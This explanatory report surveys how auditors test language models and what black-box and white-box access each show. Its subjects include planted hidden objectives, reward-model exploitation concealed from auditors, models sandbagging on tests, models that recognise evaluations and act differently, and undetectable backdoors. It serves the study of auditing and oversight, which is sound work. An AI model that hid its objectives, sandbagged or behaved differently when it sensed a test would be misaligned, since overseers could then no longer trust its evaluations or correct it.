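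Anthropic also found cases where the descriptions suggested that the model treated a request as a refusal test and complied anyway. A model may be more likely to comply when it treats a request as fake, so an auditor can't assume that real users will see worse behaviour than the tests show. The descriptions came from an early version of the model and mostly covered transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

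Developers' findings on the size of the problem are mixed. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness had so far affected behaviour only modestly. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that by November, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this made their behaviour in real use harder to predict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of one advanced model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

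Anthropic concluded from its experiments on Sonnet 4.5 that white-box methods can help identify gaps between tests and real use, and recommended making white-box audits a standard part of safety testing before release. It also warned that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests is unlikely to give enough confidence about its behaviour in the real world, and called for more realistic tests.

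## Do auditors with more access find more hidden behaviour?

In theory, extra access can't leave an auditor worse off, because the auditor can ignore it. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) studies the mathematics behind this idea. In the paper, an experiment assigns a probability to each possible result in each possible state of the world. In an audit, the states might be "the model has a hidden flaw" and "it doesn't". Experiment A is more informative than experiment B if, for every decision that depends on the result, any expected losses achievable with B are also achievable with A.

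Blackwell proved that A is at least as informative as B if someone who has only A's result can use it, with added randomness if necessary, to generate results that follow the same probabilities as B's. For example, an auditor who knows a model's token probabilities can sample replies from them, so token probabilities are at least as informative as sampled replies. Similarly, an auditor who has a transcript T and a reading W of the model's activations can discard W, so the two together are at least as informative as T alone.

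Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, also put an upper limit on the gain. Let Y be the model's yes-or-no answer to a new input X, let T be everything the auditor has learned by prompting, and let Acc* be the accuracy of the best possible prediction of Y. Then

0 ≤ Acc*(T, W) − Acc*(T) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | T, X))

where I(Y; W | T, X) is the average amount of information that W adds about Y once the auditor knows T and X. If this is 0.005, measured with natural logarithms, W can improve accuracy by at most 5 percentage points.

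Both results apply to an ideal auditor, who never misreads evidence and has unlimited time. A real auditor who spends an hour on activations has one less hour for prompts. The argument also doesn't rank every pair of access models. If one auditor can only read activations and another can only fine-tune, neither can reproduce the other's results, and which does better may depend on the flaw.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

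Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which four teams of researchers investigated a model with a planted flaw. The model exploited errors in reward models, which imitate human ratings and score another model's replies during training. Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about 52 fictional reward-model errors, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of them and never to admit why. The model also exploited errors outside the 47, which suggests it had learned to seek high scores in general.

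After the teams finished an open-ended investigation, Anthropic told each of them about one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and whether any other behaviours had the same cause. Three teams answered correctly, and the one that failed was the only one without access to the training data. The successful teams broke through when they found the documents about reward models, because they could then read the list of errors or ask the model for it.

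The best-performing team found the documents after 90 minutes of work by one researcher. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", noted which sparse autoencoder features became active, and looked at the training texts that activated those features most. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning, which doesn't require white-box access, worked equally well with the same sentence.

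The autoencoder was more useful for explaining a particular behaviour. Searching the data with an omelette recipe that strangely includes chocolate returns other recipes, but the features active while the model writes that recipe include some about reward-model errors. Anthropic switched these features on and off and confirmed that they caused the behaviour.

Black-box methods also produced clues. When a team started the model's reply as if it were a private scratchpad, the model sometimes wrote that it was taking care not to mention reward models.

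The result is weak evidence about access, because there were only four teams. If data access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, the team without data would be the one to fail a quarter of the time. The teams also differed in their members and their access to the model. A small set of documents explained the whole flaw, which may not be true of a flaw that nobody planted. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the teams.

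### Models that hide their abilities

A model is sandbagging if it conceals what it can do, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game, run mostly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, that also tested whether auditors would wrongly flag benign models. A red team prepared five models. Two sandbagged unless the prompt contained a particular cue, so a small change to the prompt could change their behaviour. The other three were benign, although two had odd habits that might look suspicious.

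A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes on the activations to look for deception. In a second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. The team's answer counted as correct if it gave a sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging, or a benign model at most 50%.

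| Model | What it did | Probability of sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one hacking test | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Maple | Benign | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Yew | Benign | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

The team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. Fine-tuning exposed Cedar, which the team had previously called the only model fit to deploy. The rest of the change is harder to interpret because the team gave Maple and Oak the same final probability, 49%, which was right for one and wrong for the other, and had probably exaggerated its probabilities to meet the thresholds for winning.

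Prompting caused most of the mistakes in phase one. The blue team tried many system prompts, including Bible verses, expecting a sandbagger to improve more than a benign model. But the benign models improved too, each with different prompts, and some improved more than Cedar. Yew was the same small model the team used as its trusted reference, but with added layers that did nothing. The team expected Yew to be more capable, so it took the model's ordinary failures as signs of sandbagging.

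The white-box evidence pointed to Cedar more strongly than the team's conclusions did. Deception probes gave Cedar high scores on many tasks, more consistently than any other model. But the probes also reacted to harmless habits, such as Baobab's double negatives, so the team didn't rely on them. The team had enough access to suspect Cedar in phase one, but no way to tell which probe readings to believe.

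In phase two, the team trained models repeatedly on a single correct answer to a test question, written by a stronger model. This restored full performance in both sandbaggers, though the researchers only learned this about Oak after the game. The blue team ran out of time before it could train Oak on the hacking test, or Yew on anything. In the later experiment, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, but by only 13 when the prompt contained the cue. The size of the improvement after training therefore does not reliably show how much a model was hiding.

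A single demonstration sometimes improved benign models too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, which kept the team suspicious of it. Nearly every model learned to play noughts and crosses almost perfectly from one example, because the opponent always made the same moves. A single demonstration is therefore a good way to remove sandbagging but a less reliable test for it.

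The result also depended on what the demonstration showed. Training on one task restored Cedar's performance on others, but it wouldn't catch a model like Oak that sandbags selectively, so an auditor who can fine-tune still has to guess which task the model is failing on purpose. Training the models not to refuse requests did not bring out hidden abilities in either sandbagging model.

The team's success in phase two can't be credited to fine-tuning alone, because the team also had more time and already knew the models. Results also depended on how difficult the models were. In a trial game with five simpler models, the team spent 40 person-hours using only prompts and transcripts. It caught one of the two sandbaggers and cleared all three benign models. It did worse in the main game, despite having six times as many hours and much more access.

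### The same auditor with different tools

*AuditBench* separates access from skill by using the same auditor throughout, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. It has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, which cover 14 hidden behaviours. For each behaviour, the researchers trained two models on sample conversations and two on documents describing the behaviour. They trained all 56 not to confess. The auditor investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses, and succeeds if any of them is right. The researchers compared 13 sets of tools, with 16 runs per model for each set.

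Among the sets of tools were the following:

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Usual label | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Setting the start of a reply, having the model write the user's turn, or having it continue plain text | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| 50 conversations already collected by Petri | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Continuing plain text, in batches | Black-box | 58.0% |
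| Writing the user's turn, in batches | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Setting the start of a reply, in batches | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

In the batch versions, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, and the agent sees all the replies. These were the three best tools. White-box tools helped with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had only seen good examples of keeping it secret. On these models, the five white-box tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. When the training had also penalised confessions, white-box tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average.

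These figures compare tools more than levels of access. The batch tools supplied many more replies than the agent would have collected alone. Three of the five white-box tools gave the agent a fixed report on 50 general prompts, so it couldn't use them to compare the model's activations on two prompts it chose, which an auditor looking for a boundary would want to do. The best black-box tools also depend on access that many commercial products don't offer, such as the ability to sample the user's turn.

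A tool's success also varied with the behaviour. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, a second model that describes activations in words, and in 15 with either of two batch tools.

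Another behaviour had a hidden trigger, the user's employer. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this. But when the model wrote the user's turns, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. This prompted the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies. The agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 on another.

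### Why accurate tools did not always help

The researchers also checked, without involving the agent, whether each tool's output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this check barely improved the agent's success rate.

This was partly because the agent underused its tools. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue plain text, it never did. When it could set the start of the model's reply, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway. The batch tools avoided this problem by generating varied inputs automatically.

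Other tools distracted the agent from more useful work. With Petri's conversations to read, it tested the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone. It got better at finding models that defer to users even when the users are wrong, succeeding in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But for a behaviour involving animal welfare, its successes fell from 60 to 37. Steering towards honesty hurt results more, because the steered models often claimed to have faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those false claims.

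Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Recognising that evidence fits a known behaviour is much easier than inferring an unknown behaviour from it.

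*Introspection Adapters* avoids some of this difficulty by having the model propose the explanation. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one small set of extra weights on roughly 600 models with known planted behaviours, so that each model would describe its own. An auditor can then attach these weights to another model built from the same base. With this tool, the *AuditBench* agent succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% for the next best tool in their comparison and 44% for the best white-box tool. The lead may be smaller, since *AuditBench* now reports 58.0% for its best batch tool.

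The adapter also generated claims of some form of sandbagging in 33% of its answers about the two sandbagging models from Taylor and colleagues' game, compared with 16% of its answers about *AuditBench* models that don't sandbag. This difference is useful evidence, but it is far from enough to establish whether a single model sandbags.

### When does reading activations help?

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, gave auditors a narrower task. The auditor, a small language model, had to guess another model's secret from one exchange, with or without a tool's output. They used three kinds of secret: a word that the audited model hints at in a guessing game, an encoded instruction that it obeys without revealing, and the user's gender, which affects its advice. Some prompts were ordinary requests, and others tried to make the audited model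 reveal the secret directly.

The table shows the best result for each kind of tool. The figures are percentages of correct guesses, except for the encoded instruction, where the closest of five guesses is scored out of 100. Random guessing would score 50% for gender.

| Secret | Prompts | Exchange only | Best black-box tool | Best white-box tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Ordinary | 42 | Not tested | 85 |
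| Word | Direct | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Encoded instruction | Ordinary | 24 | Not tested | 49 |
| Encoded instruction | Direct | 13 | 97 | 52 |
| User's gender | Ordinary | 52 | Not tested | 85 |
| User's gender | Direct | 50 | 98 | 87 |

On direct prompts, having the model write the user's turn, a black-box method, was the best tool for every secret. The best white-box tool varied. Written descriptions of autoencoder features were best for gender, but on ordinary prompts they scored below the plain exchange for the encoded instruction. An auditor who didn't know what kind of secret to expect couldn't have picked the best tool in advance, so the last column somewhat overstates how well that auditor would do.

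White-box tools did best when the model was using its secret. A model has to represent gold in some way to give a hint about "gold", but it can refuse to reveal the word without representing it. An auditor should therefore read activations both during ordinary tasks and when asking about the secret.

The same experiment shows how far a real auditor can fall short of Blackwell's ideal one, which would ignore useless readings. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues took the readings from the original model, which had no secret. With these readings, the small auditor's success at guessing the word on ordinary prompts fell from 42% to between 9% and 30%, depending on the tool.

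*Pando* also holds the evidence from prompting constant. Zhong and colleagues trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules based on up to four of ten listed facts. An auditing agent saw the same ten decisions whether or not it also had the output of one tool, and had to predict further decisions. Some models' decisions came with a true explanation of the rule, some with a false one, and some with none.

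When the model's explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were false or missing, gradient-based methods improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Autoencoders and two other ways of studying a model's internals gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues' analysis suggests that gradients tracked the facts that drove the decision, while the other methods' readings mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt and their values. White-box access may therefore help most when a model doesn't give a true explanation, and even then the benefit depends on the tool.

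### Flaws that nobody planted

In all these studies, researchers planted the flaws, and how they did it can affect which tools seem to work. In an earlier version of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models without unrelated conversations. This left traces of the secret in the activations and made white-box tools unrealistically effective at finding the word. For the later version, they added ten times as much unrelated material as material about the secret.

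Training can also make white-box tools look worse than they are. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with a method that damaged their general abilities less. They also tested the logit lens, which shows what words a model would predict from its activations partway through its calculations. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more the logit lens tended to help identify its rule. *Pando*'s poor results for this tool may therefore be partly due to damaged models.

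Natural flaws might also be harder to find because they are present before an auditor starts comparing models. Shenoy and colleagues tested this by using two *AuditBench* models as the base for training a new adapter. The adapter described the models' hidden behaviours in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviours came from later training. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. Most of the evidence also comes from open models with 2 billion to 70 billion parameters, which are much less capable than today's leading systems.

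Nearly all the auditors also knew there was something to find. Every *AuditBench* model has a hidden behaviour, and the agent is not penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. Cywiński and colleagues told their auditor what kind of secret to look for. Limited-parameter fine-tuning also starts from examples of a suspected behaviour. Lamerton and Roger's static tests found nothing without the politician's name.

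Of the studies described here, only the sandbagging game asked auditors to identify benign models as well as sandbagging ones. The blue team wrongly flagged all three benign models as sandbagging in phase one, and still flagged two of them once it could fine-tune.

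## What can an audit claim with the access it had?

The auditors in the sandbagging game had to decide whether each model was hiding something, which is one of the hardest questions an audit can address. Many auditors try to support more modest claims. The access they need depends on the claim, and evidence for one claim can look like evidence for another. For example, if 10,000 prompts produce no harmful reply, a reader may wrongly conclude that no prompt would.

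### Four claims and the evidence they need

| Claim | Least access that could support it | Form of evidence | What would overturn it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some input produces the behaviour | Black-box | One prompt, with fresh replies from the unmodified system | Further replies that don't show the behaviour, or a mistake by the judge | A chatbot writes a phishing email in 31 of 40 replies to the same prompt |
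| The rate on a stated distribution of inputs is below c | Black-box, plus a random sample of those inputs | Enough scored replies to put the upper confidence limit below c | A larger sample with a higher rate, or signs that the sample wasn't random | 3,000 customer messages, picked at random, draw no insults, so the rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence |
| No input produces the behaviour | Black-box if the auditor can try every input, otherwise the weights or code | An exhaustive test, or a proof that covers every input | One verified counterexample, or an error in the proof | A bank's payment software rejects any transfer above £1,000, so no message can make its AI agent send more in one transfer |
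| The behaviour depends on a stated mechanism | Reading the mechanism's internal state, and usually changing it | Changing the mechanism changes the behaviour, and similar changes elsewhere don't | The behaviour survives without the mechanism | Removing one direction from a model's activations cuts its refusals from 90.6% to 0.2% |

One prompt is enough to prove that some input produces a behaviour, however the auditor found the prompt. Gradients or training data can make the search much shorter, but the proof still comes from running the prompt on the unmodified system and observing the behaviour.

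A claim about a rate depends on where the inputs come from. To claim a rate for real use, an auditor needs a random sample of real requests, which even auditors with deep access to a model may not have. For example, METR's team at Anthropic has no access to customer data, so it can't draw such a sample itself.

The claim that no input produces a behaviour is literally false for most language models, because they give every possible reply some probability unless the sampler excludes unlikely tokens. The claim therefore needs a threshold, as in "no input raises p(x) to τ". But Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

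An auditor with the weights could in principle prove that a model lacks a behaviour, rather than only test for it. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, where a model panders to the user's opinions. With queries alone, an auditor can only look for cases of pandering. But if the model's activations contained no information about whether the user was liberal or conservative, the model couldn't be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. In practice, one probe might miss information that another kind would find, and thorough analysis of large models remains an open problem.

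For some small classifiers, even the full weights may not help an auditor find a hidden trigger. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built one of Goldwasser and colleagues' hidden triggers with ordinary scientific software, and their statistical tests found no difference between the tampered networks and clean ones.

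It can be easier to prove something about a whole system than about the model inside it. In the payment example, the auditor reads the code that enforces the limit and doesn't need to know what the model might try to do. The proof fails if the code has a bug. It also doesn't rule out several transfers of £1,000 each, so the auditor should make clear that the claim covers only single transfers.

Queries alone can't establish which mechanism produces a behaviour, because different mechanisms can produce identical outputs, as He and colleagues' pair of networks shows. Recording one internal unit was enough to tell those networks apart, but only because the auditor was choosing between known candidates. With a real model, the auditor usually has to change the suspected mechanism and see whether the behaviour changes too.

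### Who has to prove what

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a hypothesis test. They write g(f) for the amount by which a system f exceeds a limit, so f complies if g(f) ≤ 0. For two of the claims above, g could be:

- Rate: g(f) = (rate of the behaviour) − c
- Worst case: g(f) = (highest p(x) for any input x in a set S) − η, where η is the highest probability the rule allows

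The auditor then chooses whether to presume that the model complies with the limit on harmful replies. Suppose the limit is one in 1,000, and 100 random requests produce no harmful replies. An auditor who presumes compliance has no grounds to object, but one who presumes non-compliance would need about 3,000 replies, none of them harmful, to clear the model at the usual 5% level. The choice matters because a model at ten times the limit would produce no harmful replies to 100 requests 37% of the time.

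When a limit applies to the worst case and S is too large to test in full, an auditor who presumes non-compliance could never clear a model by sampling, while one who presumes compliance could clear it after a very weak search.

Cen and Alur show how a law can leave this choice open. New York City requires bias audits of software that helps employers choose whom to hire. The city's rules call for enough data to make the results "statistically significant", but don't specify which hypothesis the auditor should try to reject. If the auditor presumes that the software is fair, a significant result can only be evidence of bias, so no amount of data can confirm fairness, and employers have a reason to release as little data as possible. If the auditor presumes bias, employers have a reason to supply more.

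### Is black-box access enough?

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Training data, training methods and a model's architecture all give clues about its behaviour, but the same data or method can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness. To find out how a particular model behaves, an auditor has to test that model.

They also see practical advantages in black-box tests. The developer doesn't have to reveal trade secrets, and the auditor can try situations that haven't come up yet. The same test works on models with different designs and is cheap to repeat, so an auditor can compare products or retest one after an update.

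Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. The auditor has to guess which inputs matter, can't test a safety filter separately from the model behind it, and can't rely on the model's explanations of its own decisions. A failed test also does little to help the developer find the cause, and training the model on the failed examples may leave the underlying fault in place. Casper and colleagues add that a weak audit can do harm by giving the public unjustified confidence in a system.

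The two positions are compatible, because a type of access can be necessary without being sufficient. Cen and Alur acknowledge that black-box tests can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. They describe how, around 2017, Facebook's ranking system gave emotional reactions five times the weight of likes, which spread emotional content more widely. An auditor who could read the system's objectives might have questioned this choice years before a whistleblower made it public. Casper and colleagues count queries among the tools white-box auditors use.

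Cen and Alur differ from Casper and colleagues on how much access to give by default. Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need access to the whole development process, partly because tests designed around one system are hard to use on others. For New York's hiring law, which concerns rates, they doubt that an auditor who knows the distribution of applicants needs more than black-box access. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever an audit calls for closer scrutiny. Their case is strongest for rare failures and claims about mechanisms, where queries provide the least evidence.

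Black-box results can misrepresent a system's behaviour in practice. A model that recognises tests may behave differently with real users, and a company can send an auditor's queries to a different model. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they say that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to that behaviour, though they list the possibility of a company switching models among the questions they leave open.

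### Can tests rule out a hidden objective?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that governments increasingly ask for evidence that behavioural tests can't provide. Their main example is the claim that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective during tests can produce the same results as a model that has no hidden objective.

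When Lamerton and Roger told the auditor neither the politician nor the condition in their secret-loyalty audits, their static tests found no loyalty in either the models trained to have it or the ordinary models those were trained from.

Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks. For each, they compared the access an outsider would need to check the required claims with the access outside evaluators typically had. Evaluators typically lacked some of the access they needed under all 21 frameworks. California's SB 53, for instance, requires developers to report on catastrophic risks but lets them write the reports themselves. Singapore's AI Verify came closest, because it mainly covers properties that outsiders can test, such as bias and robustness to specified inputs.

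The comparison is limited because only four of the 21 were checked against the original legal texts. It also used the access typical of 2024 and 2025, which was narrower than what some evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have now.

Their remedy is a voluntary trial of a new kind of evidence. A developer makes a claim of the form "the model reliably does Φ in context C", for example that it refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. Besides refusal rates, the developer supplies:

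- A linear probe that predicts from the activations whether a prompt calls for refusal. It must rank a random prompt of that kind above a random other prompt at least 95% of the time.
- A patching experiment, which replaces some activations with those from another prompt, to identify components that refusal depends on. Disabling them must lower the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations.
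- A comparison of the model before and after safety training, to show that the probe's direction or the components emerged during that training.

An independent verifier repeats all three analyses in a secure enclave, a protected computer that runs the model without revealing its weights. The verifier works within a fixed computing limit, such as one day on a single H100 chip, and publishes the outcome even if the results don't replicate.

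Seth and Sankarapu take most seriously the objection that this evidence could be as fragile as the tests it supplements. A probe can make accurate predictions from a feature that plays no part in producing the refusal. They answer that three kinds of evidence are harder to get wrong together than one. But all three come from the same model and may use the same prompts, so they aren't fully independent. Seth and Sankarapu also acknowledge that a developer could train a model to do well on the probe.

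Others object that the methods are immature. The trial's proponents reply that this is why it should be voluntary. They consider only probes and smaller-scale patching feasible now, on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Full patching on models with 405 billion or more parameters isn't yet practical in an enclave, and neither is the before-and-after comparison, which requires the model as it was before safety training. The proponents also cite Anthropic's hidden-objective game as evidence that tools for studying a model's internals help auditors. This is weak evidence, because the team that failed lacked the training data as well as access to the model's internals.

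A larger problem is that the trial wouldn't test the claims that prompted it. It covers only claims that a verifier can check on a set of test prompts, which excludes "the model has no hidden objective". For example, a model with a hidden trigger could pass all three analyses if the test prompts didn't include the trigger, and the verifier would learn how the model usually refuses without learning whether it always refuses.

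Another approach is to limit what the system can do, whatever the model's objectives, as the bank does with its £1,000 cap. Seth and Sankarapu see such controls as complementary because they reduce the damage a model can do but don't establish what its objectives are. A regulator who mainly wants to prevent damage may find a claim about the controls more useful than one about the model's objectives, and it is often easier to prove.

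### Is the audited system the one in use?

An auditor's conclusions may be correct but apply to a different system from the one people use. Many customers reach a model through a reseller, which can save money by secretly sending requests to a cheaper model. *KBF* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) detects this by asking obscure factual questions near the edge of a model's knowledge. A model often gives the same answer to such a question each time, right or wrong, while other models answer differently.

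The auditors first ask the official service each question more than once to measure how often its answers are inconsistent. Claude Opus 4.6 gave inconsistent answers to 4.3% of 681 questions. They then ask the reseller's version the same questions and test whether its answers differ from the official ones more often than this variation could explain. One reseller's version of Opus 4.6 differed from the official answers 47.9% of the time.

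In controlled tests, the method caught all 155 cases where a model was replaced by one in the same price tier or a cheaper one, and it raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine models. Fang and colleagues then tested 28 model endpoints, the addresses to which customers' software sends requests, on six reseller platforms. Seven were inconsistent with the official service, and six of these were supposed to be Claude models. Two of the seven were close to the threshold. The test shows only that the answers differ, so it can't establish that a reseller swapped the model.

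A check costs less than a dollar, not counting the cost of preparing the questions, so an auditor can afford to repeat it. It is less sensitive when a reseller substitutes only some requests. The share the reseller had to replace before the check caught it 95% of the time ranged from 15% to 55%, depending on the models. A reseller that recognised the questions could also evade the check by forwarding them to the genuine model.

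An endpoint can pass even if its behavioural boundaries have moved. Fang and colleagues designed their method to ignore changes to the system prompt and temperature because honest resellers also make them, but these changes can affect when a model refuses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term "configuration drift" for the wider problem, in which the model stays the same while the company changes a filter, a tool or the rules for routing requests. It also warns that a company may have riskier versions of a model than the one it submits for audit.

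An auditor can check for drift by sending some of the boundary pairs from the report to the live product through an ordinary customer account. If a pair no longer falls on opposite sides of the boundary, something has changed since the audit. The auditor should repeat this check regularly, with pairs that the published report doesn't include.

Keeping some pairs private matters because a company may try to manipulate the results. *Fade to grey* (Le Merrer and Tredan, 2026) compares this to the "Dieselgate" scandal, in which a carmaker's vehicles lowered their emissions when they detected a test. The paper also explains that a company with a large model could change it after an audit while keeping every answer the auditor had seen. Repeating the same prompts wouldn't reveal the change, but new ones might.

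Deeper access gives a company other ways to manipulate an audit, because it can doctor whatever it discloses. Le Merrer and Tredan cite research showing that a company could supply a misleading selection of its data that an auditor couldn't distinguish from an honest one. They recommend relying on as few disclosures as possible and backing those with outside enforcement, such as a legal right to inspect the company's servers.

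This argument counts more against trusting documents than against giving auditors the weights. An auditor who has the weights can run the model and observe its behaviour directly, but still has to confirm that the public product uses the same weights. A cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any weight changes, could help if the auditor can verify which weights the live servers use. The auditor would also need hashes of the filters and system prompt to confirm that the whole system matched.

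### The security cost of deeper access

Developers have reasons to limit access even when they have nothing to hide. In February 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network.

Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, rate each kind of access by how much it would help someone steal or misuse a model. Access to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind, because an attacker could remove its safety training or plant a backdoor. Reading the internals carries a high risk of theft. Queries are among the safest kinds of access overall, but still carry a high risk of jailbreaks and a medium risk that someone will copy the model by training another on its replies. They describe the ratings, which depend on context, as indicative.

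It matters which copy of the model the auditor can change. An attacker who alters the deployed model affects all its users. An auditor can avoid this by fine-tuning an isolated copy, which Hurel and colleagues list among their safeguards against jailbreaks. Keeping the copy on the developer's servers, where the auditor can't download it, also lowers the risk of theft.

Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work at the developer's offices, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear sites. Contracts could require auditors to keep information confidential, as financial auditors must. Casper and colleagues argue that such measures could make auditors no more of a risk than the developer's own staff. Staff may even be the greater risk, since rival companies regularly try to hire them.

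Security measures can also make an audit easier to manipulate. Hurel and colleagues recommend recording auditors' sessions and reviewing their queries, which would help catch someone trying to copy the model. But a developer who can read the queries will learn which behaviours the auditor is testing. An independent security team could review the queries instead and share them with the developer only after the audit or if something looks suspicious.

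### What the report should disclose

Published reports often leave out what a reader needs in order to judge their claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that, as of December 2025, developers' accounts of outside testing often omitted the methods and sometimes didn't name the evaluators. Suppose an auditor has searched for prompts that make a bank's chatbot reveal other customers' details. The report could include:

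- **Handles:** The auditors could set the user's messages and the system prompt, and read the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens. They had no access to activations, weights or training data. They tested the version in public use on 3 March, with its filters on.
- **Strategies:** They used direct requests, paraphrases and an automated search, all chosen before testing began. An appendix gives the instructions for the search program and the judge.
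- **Budgets:** They sent 60,000 queries and worked for 80 hours. The automated search used 45,000 of the queries and found nothing.
- **What they did not try:** They tested only English, and no conversation was longer than 20 turns. They did not fine-tune the model, because the bank refused permission, or test uploaded images, because they ran out of time.

The report should give a reason for each omission, so that readers can tell whether a follow-up audit would need more access or just more time. It should also say which tests the auditors ran on which models. For example, the auditors in the sandbagging game never fine-tuned Yew, so a report that listed fine-tuning as a method without saying which models were fine-tuned would have misled readers about Yew's result.
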